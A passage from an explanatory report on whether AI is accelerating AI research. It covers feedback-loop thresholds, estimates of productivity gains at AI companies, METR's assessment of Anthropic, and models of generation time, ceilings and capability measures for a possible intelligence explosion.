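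But companies kept buying more chips, so researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5x a year for a model that is tiny by current standards, which is hard to reconcile with progress of only 1.5x a year at small scale.

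### How fast research effort grows

Research effort combines people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that help with research. If companies choose the cheapest mix of these inputs, the growth rate of effort is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. They assume that total effort triples each year, which gives an r of 1 when efficiency also triples.

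The spending shares are mostly unknown. If AI agents still do too little to matter, research effort grows between twofold and 3.3-fold a year, whatever the shares of staff and chips. With algorithms improving threefold a year, r is then between 0.9 and 1.6. In one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the same share applied to all research, and each year staff doubled and computing power grew 3.3-fold, effort would grow 2.8-fold a year and r would be about 1.1.

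AI agents could change this quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. No company has published how much of its research budget goes to running AI agents. If agents accounted for 10 per cent of spending and their use grew tenfold a year while everything else tripled, total effort would grow 3.4-fold, and threefold progress would imply an r of 0.9 instead of 1.

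Total spending is another possible measure of effort, but analysts would have to adjust it for prices, and the price of computing falls quickly while wages don't. The periods also differ, since the estimate of threefold progress uses models from 2012 to 2023 and the figures for staff growth come from 2022 to 2025. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the ratio understates r.

### When only AI labour grows

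Staff and computing power have grown together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. This doesn't matter if both keep growing at the same rate, but in a software explosion AI labour would grow while computing power stayed fixed. Whitfill and Wu's condition implies that this halves r if the two inputs have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1.

Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for fixed experimental computing, from 4 to 3, is small by this standard. Their model gives labour and computing power equal weights, so if computing power had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the reduction would be from 4 to 2, and their final estimate would be 0.8 instead of 1.2. They defend the smaller reduction by arguing that the number of frontier-scale experiments has hardly grown, so the growth in computing power may have contributed less than its size suggests.

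Applying any of these figures to automated research also requires an assumption about how AI effort compares with human effort. Cunningham and colleagues combine people and AI systems into one quantity, R, so that human data can predict the returns to AI effort, which assumes that both have the same diminishing returns. Aghion and colleagues' argument about the time people need to learn what others have discovered suggests that AI could do better than people.

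An experiment by METR suggests that returns diminish faster for current AI agents than for human programmers. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each further 1 per cent of speed took the human competitors about $2,500 worth of labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Adding more of the same agents would therefore have brought little further progress.

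The result comes from a single run on a small model, and it covers only one generation of agents. A more capable system might find improvements that those agents would miss however many copies were run. The return to running more copies of an AI system could therefore be low even if the return to making the system more capable is high.

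## How strongly AI capability raises research output

Until about 2025, a more capable AI model added almost nothing to AI research, because people did nearly all of the work. Since then, AI companies have reported large gains from coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. A feedback loop depends on how much each further improvement in the models raises research effort. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the hardest part of the loop to measure.

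### Three factors with a product above 1

In their model, the loop runs from software efficiency A to AI capability, then to research effort R and back to better algorithms. It produces a self-sustaining acceleration if

return to research × AI-to-research elasticity × capability response > 1

The return to research is r, as before. The AI-to-research elasticity, e, is the percentage rise in research effort caused by a one per cent rise in AI capability. The capability response, h, is the percentage rise in capability caused by a one per cent rise in efficiency.

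The condition follows from the earlier rule for adding up feedback loops. The direct loop still has strength 1 − β, but the loop through AI research has strength λeh instead of λ, so the total exceeds 1 if r × eh > 1. If AI does all the research and every doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour, eh is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. While people still do much of the work, eh is probably smaller, so r has to be larger to meet the condition.

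To give e and h numerical values, Cunningham and colleagues need a scale for capability. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks, and define capability as the exponential of that score. An e of 0.15 then means that one extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent. A different scale would change e and h in opposite directions, but their product would stay the same.

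For r they use 1, which assumes that research effort, like efficiency, triples each year.

Cunningham and colleagues set h to 6.5, the slope of a line fitted to ECI scores and the logarithm of training compute, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They consider this the best-measured part of the condition, but the measurement is for compute, and they have to assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms helps as much. This may be wrong if new algorithms work better at large scale. For capability itself to accelerate, h must also not fall much as efficiency grows. They think it won't, because ECI scores have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude.

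With r = 1 and h = 6.5, the condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Equivalently, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency must double research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

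### The estimate of 9 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence on e. Their rough estimate starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown any gain in engineers' productivity, so they treat the gain as zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 divided by 16, or about 9 per cent per point.

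The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, well short of 1. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, staff would have had to become about twelve times as productive.

The fourfold gain is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It comes from the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead belongs to a different model, Opus 4.8. The gain also covers only people's productivity, and research needs computing power for experiments too. If labour and experiments have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, four times the labour only doubles research effort. The estimate then drops to about 4 per cent per point and the product to 0.28.

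The 9 per cent figure may also be too low for the newest models, because it is an average over a period in which e was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If e had risen in a straight line from zero and averaged 9 per cent, it would have ended at about 17 per cent, just above the threshold. The result also depends on r. Published estimates of algorithmic progress imply values of r between 0.37 and 2.1, which would put the product anywhere between 0.2 and 1.2.

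The calibration therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate e without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, e equals the share spent on running AI agents, multiplied by a number for how much extra agent computing one ECI point is worth. Data from 2023 imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3, which means one point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more computing for agents.

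If agents took 10 per cent of the budget, one ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Agents would need about half the budget to reach the threshold at the higher estimate, and even the whole budget would fall just short at the lower one. To match the survey-based 9 per cent, they would need 29 to 58 per cent of the budget. This suggests that the staff's figure is too high or that the trade-off has changed since 2023. The trade-off is uncertain because it combines two studies of different tasks and model generations.

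### Trials, surveys and counts of code

The most rigorous evidence on AI and software work, which is also the oldest, comes from a randomised trial that METR ran with experienced open-source developers in the first half of 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers took about 20 per cent longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools.

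METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gained the most from AI, the remaining data understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure how long each task took developers who ran several agents at once. Becker and colleagues judged the new results unreliable and decided to redesign the experiment.

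The other figures come from surveys and company records:

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates of their productivity gain |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | about 4 times | Staff's own estimates |
| Anthropic's merged code, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times | Lines added to its software per engineer per day |
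| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | 100 times | Growth in the share of research computing used for internal coding agents |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI research work that Claude leads |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | about 12 times | Staff's own estimates with the best internal model |

The self-assessments are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey used in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the October figure comes partly from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence.

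Even if the staff's answers were accurate, they would not be enough to calculate the AI-to-research elasticity, e. The staff compared their work with what they could do without AI, but e depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 ECI points is 9 per cent per point. If most of the gain had come with the last few points, e would now be far higher.

Comparing two successive surveys gets closer to the right quantity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the twelvefold gain is double what staff reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had really doubled, the condition would hold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5.

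But staff may also get more done by running more agents rather than better ones. OpenAI's hundredfold rise is in the computing that agents use, which doesn't measure their contribution to research. OpenAI also gave only the growth, so the agents' share of computing could have gone from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

Code is only one part of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the total amount of code only up to a limit. For example, if engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every line still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise must therefore mean that the other work has also become faster, or that each line now needs less of it. In the second case, engineers may be writing code that wasn't worth writing before,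 so eight times as much code could bring much less than eight times the progress.

The share of work that AI leads is an even less direct measure. AI could lead 26 per cent of the work but do it no faster than people would have. Even if it did that part instantly, the whole would be done only about 1.35 times as fast if the rest took as long as before. The share can also grow because AI takes on extra tasks of little value.

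Tests of research ability show where AI helps, but their results can't be converted into a percentage of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons of AI research decisions in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Anthropic's 2025 models. AI models generally do better on optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours, but they fail most of the complex debugging problems.

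If AI can speed up only some kinds of research, the feedback loop will weaken as that research progresses. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computation falls by 45 per cent, but further improvements to the same process can cut what remains by at most about 9 per cent.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not be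 surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the choice of method has a large effect on this estimate. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4.

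METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but considers this estimate very uncertain. Employees told the team that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important.

METR also gives reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The emphasis on checkable tasks may not matter much for a feedback loop within AI research, because a lot of the work of improving algorithms is also easy to check. It matters more for predicting what AI can do in other fields.

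Few people can check the result, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside, because the case for a lasting change in pace depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that a single jump with Mythos could explain the public models taken alone.

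Anthropic's estimates have moved towards METR's. Its August risk report stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. A later Anthropic system card put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer, unreleased models in its data.

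Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, if AI is a plausible cause, as a threshold for extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised the company's own analysis within weeks (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

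### From a doubled pace to the strength of the feedback

A company can progress faster without any feedback if it spends more. In Jones's equation with r = 1, the growth rate of efficiency eventually doubles if research effort grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, even if AI does none of the work. Anthropic's staff and computing power were both growing, so METR had to consider causes of faster progress other than feedback.

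The team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. This is sensible, because a one-off breakthrough should raise capability and then leave the pace of progress much as it was. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, so outsiders can't tell how well METR separated AI's contribution from other factors, such as extra computing power for experiments.

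Even if AI caused the whole doubling, the feedback could be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose the product reh is 0.5, and staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates. For each unit of progress that these outside inputs produce, better AI adds another half unit, that half adds a quarter, and so on, which comes to two units in all. More generally, a product below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − reh):

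| Product reh | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
| --- | --- |
| 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

METR's central estimate and its range of 1.3 to 3 are therefore compatible with products from 0.23 to 0.67, all too low for self-sustaining acceleration. The rough calibration, at 0.56, would produce about the pace METR found. In all these cases, progress would slow if outside inputs stopped growing.

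However, the formula gives the pace only after it has had time to settle. Progress at Anthropic has been unusually fast for about a year and may still be speeding up. If so, a doubling could also be an early stage of a loop with a product above 1. To distinguish such a loop from a pace that will settle, researchers would have to see whether the pace levels off while the outside inputs grow steadily. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

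*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate researchers' productivity. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because of uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it. If labour and experimental compute count equally, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of these numbers. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate for today to about 10 times.

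Cotra notes that this agrees well with the staff's own estimate of 12, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the calculation magnifies any error in METR's figure. With her starting assumptions and no adjustment for harder ideas, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires labour to be only 2 to 3 times as productive, while a speed-up of 3 requires it to be 16 to 25 times as productive. Almost any estimate from the staff would have fallen between 2 and 25.

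### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and, in their view, feasibly share. The most relevant items are:

| Unknown | Data that would help |
| --- | --- |
| Progress in algorithms | Training compute of models released since 2024; efficiency gains at several scales |
| Growth in research effort | Staff by seniority and role; spending on experiments by area and year; total research spending with an index of prices |
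| Contribution of AI to research | Spending on agents by area and year; the share of technical advances that AI produces; agents' results on real training problems; interviews about what AI does badly |
| Effect of more capable AI | A randomised trial that measures the gain in productivity from extra capability |
| Other feedback loops | Computing power used after the main stage of training; spending on data; revenue; how financing costs respond to better models |

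The share of research spending that goes to running agents is probably the easiest useful number for a company to disclose. Researchers could use it to decide how much weight agents should have in the growth of research effort, and to make a second estimate of e that doesn't depend on self-assessments. A company could publish it without revealing how its agents speed up research. Avoiding that disclosure was McCandlish's main reason for the redactions.

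The randomised trial would narrow the estimate most, because it would measure e directly. A company could give a new model to some research teams a few weeks before the others, while keeping every team's staff and computing budgets the same. It would then compare the teams' improvements in training efficiency, rather than the amount of code they wrote. No one would have to work without AI, a requirement that was the main problem in METR's second trial.

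The two models should differ by several ECI points. With a one-point difference, the company would have to distinguish a 15 per cent gain from a 9 per cent gain, and random differences between teams could easily hide the gap. With a five-point difference, research effort would rise about 2.2-fold at the threshold but only 1.5-fold at the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Researchers would need time to learn how to use the new model, and teams would have to keep their discoveries to themselves until the trial ended. The company would also have to repeat the trial with later models, since e changes as AI improves.

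## Cycle time, ceilings and the choice of capability measure

Even a precise estimate of reh would show only whether AI research can accelerate by itself. How fast it accelerates also depends on delays that the usual equations leave out. In the power law and in Jones's equation, any gain in A immediately raises dA/dt. In practice, a company has to train a better model, test it and deploy it before that model can help build the next one.

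### The time for one round of feedback

Ord calls the time that one full round takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he replaces the continuous growth equation with one that moves in steps:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

A_n is capability after n rounds, and f(A_n) is the gain from the next round. If every round takes a year, ten years contain ten rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after ten years, however fast f grows. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the solution to the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year. With yearly rounds, A eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite, reaching 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806 in the next three.

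A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Let T_n be the length of the nth round. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions both hold: the sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and A grows without bound as the number of rounds increases.

If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds shrink towards zero, but their total length, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Only finitely many rounds therefore fit into any finite period, and A stays finite throughout it no matter how much each round adds. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, and A becomes infinite even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

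In practice, the time each round takes probably can't keep shrinking forever. In Hutter's example, the first five doublings of computer speed take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 years. If a doubling can't take less than a month, each later one takes a month. Speed has then doubled six times by year 4, a 64-fold gain, and twelve more times by year 5, which brings the total gain to about 260,000-fold. Because the doubling time is now fixed, growth is exponential, at 4,096-fold a year.

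The result depends heavily on the minimum:

| Shortest possible doubling | Gain at year 4 | Gain at year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| One month | 64-fold | 262,144-fold |
| One week | 256-fold | about 10^18-fold |
| No minimum | infinite | – |

An analyst who looks only at doubling times could miss a minimum generation time. If A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in yearly generations, its doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half. The doubling time approaches zero, but each generation still takes a year, so there is no singularity.

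Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. First, while AI takes over research, the rounds shorten from human to machine speed and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues as a much faster exponential until A approaches some ceiling. A power law fitted during the first phase would wrongly predict a singularity.

### How short the rounds could become

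AI research contains loops of very different lengths. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better pretraining method takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own tools will probably run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

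Training time is the most obvious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that progress would still accelerate if developers had to train each generation from scratch, but more slowly. In its simulations, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. With a 100-day first run, the explosion takes more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme.

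Forethought presents this as a rough research note. Its theoretical argument assumes that training runs keep getting shorter as software improves, which is reasonable for a while. But if setting up, checking and deploying a model takes a fixed minimum time, Ord's theorem rules out a singularity. Progress could still accelerate a lot before that minimum stops cycles from getting shorter.

The length of these rounds would be fairly easy to measure. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and later training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it. A company could instead record when researchers find an improvement and when a model containing it starts to help with research.

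### A threshold with a delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the generation time with the strength of the feedback. His model contains two opposing effects of a small rise in capability. AI becomes more useful for research, which raises later research productivity by some percentage, the gain. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which lowers productivity by some percentage, the hardening. Burtsev divides them:

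reproduction number = gain / hardening

Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if the reproduction number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1. In Jones's equation with fully automated research and fixed computing power, the gain is λ and the hardening is β, so the reproduction number is the return to research, r. With partial automation it is reh, and Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold.

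The gain counts only improvements that reach the next model, so Burtsev multiplies the potential gain by the share that survives testing, integration and training. A team in which people quickly check and use AI's ideas can therefore have a large gain, while unsupervised agents whose changes fail at these stages have a small one.

To see the effect of a delay, write Jones's equation for automated research as

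growth rate of A at time t = k × A(t)^(−β) × A(t−τ)^λ

where τ (tau) is the delay. Researchers face the difficulty of today's problems but use AI systems based on the software of τ years ago. The delay doesn't change the threshold, which is still λ/β = 1. But Burtsev shows that it limits amplification to a rate of ln(reproduction number)/τ. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is half a year, the growth rate of A can at most become 1.5 times as high every six months, or 2.25 times as high every year.

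This limit matters most when research is already fast. The table uses λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and a delay of half a year, and shows how quickly the growth rate of A is itself rising:

| Pace of progress | Rise without a delay | Rise with a delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A triples every year | 22% a year | 17% a year |
| Ten times that pace | 220% a year | 57% a year |
| A hundred times that pace | 2,200% a year | 78% a year |
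| No limit on the pace | no limit | 81% a year |

More staff and computing power can move an AI company down the table, but only shorter rounds or stronger feedback can raise the limit in the last row.

Crossing the threshold may also go undetected at first. Suppose the reproduction number has just reached 1.05, with β still 0.4 and A tripling every year. With a half-year delay, the growth rate rises by less than 2 per cent a year. Software that improved threefold this year would improve about 3.06-fold next year, and no current measurement could detect that difference. METR's plausible range for the speed-up at Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times, is far wider. Fast progress doesn't show that a company has crossed the threshold either, because extra staff and computing power can also cause it.

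A measurement at one company can also miss feedback between companies. Suppose each of three AI companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 on its own, and the ideas and tools it gets from each of the other two add 0.25. Each company's total is then 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so the three together are above the threshold of 1 even though none is above it alone.

Burtsev has no direct estimates of the gain or the hardening, and he assumes a half-year delay because it seems plausible. He proposes a test that follows several successive models and measures whether improvements in research ability are becoming more effective at producing further improvements. This test would be more informative than the slope of a benchmark score, but it requires data from inside the companies.

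### Ceilings that early data don't show

If some limit K stops A from growing, the equation needs a damping term, one that slows growth as A rises. The best-known example is logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is 1 per cent of K, the second term removes only 1 per cent of the growth. When A equals K, it removes all of it. Ord points out that modellers can add damping to faster-growing equations too. For example, take the power law with p = 1.1 and an initial growth rate of 10 per cent a year, and multiply its growth rate by (1 − A/K):

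| Level of A | Growth rate, no ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| 5,000 | 23.4% | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| 10,000 | 25.1% | 24.9% | 0% |

An analyst with data up to A = 100 would see growth accelerate in all three cases and could not tell them apart. With the lower ceiling, acceleration ends at about A = 900.

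In Burtsev's version of a ceiling, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches a fixed frontier. The reproduction number must therefore fall below 1 before capability gets there. He simulates several strengths of feedback, placing artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) halfway to the frontier and superintelligence at four fifths of the way. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formulas:

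| Potential gain | Peak reproduction number | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys in which experts expected general intelligence around 2050, and he picked the gains to illustrate different outcomes, so these dates are not forecasts. In the simulations, a rapid transition can still happen on the way to a ceiling. A loop also doesn't have to exceed the threshold of 1 by much, or at all, to bring superintelligence sooner. One that exceeds it slightly and briefly cuts the wait by about three quarters, and one that stays well below 1 still shortens it by 22 years.

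### Where the ceilings might be

Researchers have proposed limits in algorithms, hardware and data, but nobody has measured how far away they are. Ord notes that the best possible neural network may fall far short of what a different kind of algorithm could do with the same computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after AI takes over AI research, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

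The height of the ceiling would have little effect on the date of a software explosion but a large effect on its size. Under a power law with p = 1.2, A has grown a million-fold when 94 per cent of the time to the singularity has passed. The next ten orders of magnitude fall within the last 6 per cent, unless a minimum generation time spreads them out.

Some parts of AI software can improve only up to a known limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If these run at 50 per cent of maximum efficiency, further work can at most double their speed. Other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves most, because gains concentrated in those with low ceilings would soon end.

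The best possible silicon chip may likewise be far less efficient than physics allows. Construction may hold AI back before designers reach that limit. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as general intelligence. If effective computing capacity grows by 25 per cent a year, his illustrative rate, a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years. At the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips, 3.3-fold a year, it would take about four years. A shortage of computing power limits which systems companies can run, but it needn't lower the reproduction number.

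The main concern about data is what happens above the human level. Developers now improve their training data with human examples and with practice tasks based on things people have made. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this supply runs out once AI surpasses people, so AI would have to create better data than any that exists. It expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because AI systems can already produce superhuman-quality data by trial and error. This is a good answer for problems whose solutions can be checked. Ord is less confident about skills that can't be tested automatically, and adds that existing data contain little information about some fields, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.

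Researchers could look for an approaching ceiling by recording, for each part of the software, how much effort each further 1 per cent of efficiency takes. But a sudden rise in effort could instead mean that the agents doing the work have reached the limit of their own ability. METR's agents reached such a limit on NanoGPT, where they levelled off while human programmers kept finding improvements.

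### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend entirely on the scale. For example, a chess program whose Elo rating rises by the same number of points every year is improving linearly on the Elo scale. But Elo is logarithmic, and a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so those odds grow exponentially.

AI capability has the same problem. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, training compute stays fixed, and Cunningham and colleagues' value of 6.5 for the capability response holds:

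| Year | Software efficiency | Points added to the ECI | Exponential of the ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.1 | about 1,260 |
| 2 | 9 | 14.3 | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 27 | 21.4 | 2 billion |

None of these figures is the true growth of intelligence, because researchers have not agreed on a unit for intelligence or even on its definition. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, not the number of skills a system already has.

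The choice of scale can also decide whether growth counts as accelerating. If A follows e^(0.05t²), its growth rate rises steadily, but the growth rate of its logarithm, 0.05t², falls. A singularity would appear on both scales, because A and its logarithm become infinite at the same time. Software efficiency at least has a concrete unit, the computing power needed for a given result.

Burtsev proposes a measure with a similar unit. Researchers would fix a set of tasks, an acceptable error rate and a list of prices, then track the cost of completing the tasks. This would separate the effect of better research from the effects of cheaper chips and easier questions. However, a task that nobody can do at the start has no initial cost, so the measure would miss some of the most important advances.

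### A time horizon can become infinite

Some measures reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by 2 percentage points a year. The system attempts an average of 10 tasks per failure at the start, then 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 in the following years. In year 5 it no longer fails, so the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite. This measure grows hyperbolically with p = 2, although the failure rate falls in a straight line. Ord compares such cases to a mathematical infinity at the edge of a black hole that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

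Ord applies the same reasoning to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests perfectly, at any length, but it might still be uncreative or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Another system might do the same work with much less computing power. Ord concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion. METR's tests also contain no tasks longer than 16 hours, so they couldn't measure a very long horizon.

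### Narrow research skill and broad capability

An intelligence explosion could appear on one measure of capability but not on another. The feedback loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, but most of the economy requires broader skills. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow part, which feeds back into research, and a broad part, which affects economic output.

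Broad capability accelerates only if the feedback is strong enough and efficiency gains keep carrying over to broad capability. Their condition requires the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A to exceed 1 even after adding a term for changes in how much carries over. Suppose this elasticity is 1.15, and each doubling of A makes a further 1 per cent gain in efficiency worth 19 per cent less to broad capability. The growth rate of A then rises by 11 per cent with each doubling, but that of broad capability falls by 10 per cent.

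This is plausible because AI learns best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are common in work on algorithms but rare in management and long-term planning. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term. But a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with everything else.

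There is little direct evidence on how much carries over. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. This may reflect slow adoption rather than narrow skills. A better test would track the same models on tasks that computers can check and on tasks that need expert judges, and measure both by the time or cost saved. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for data linking AI use in particular tasks to firms' output, which would show whether better models are affecting output outside AI research.

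## What forecasters can infer from fitted growth models

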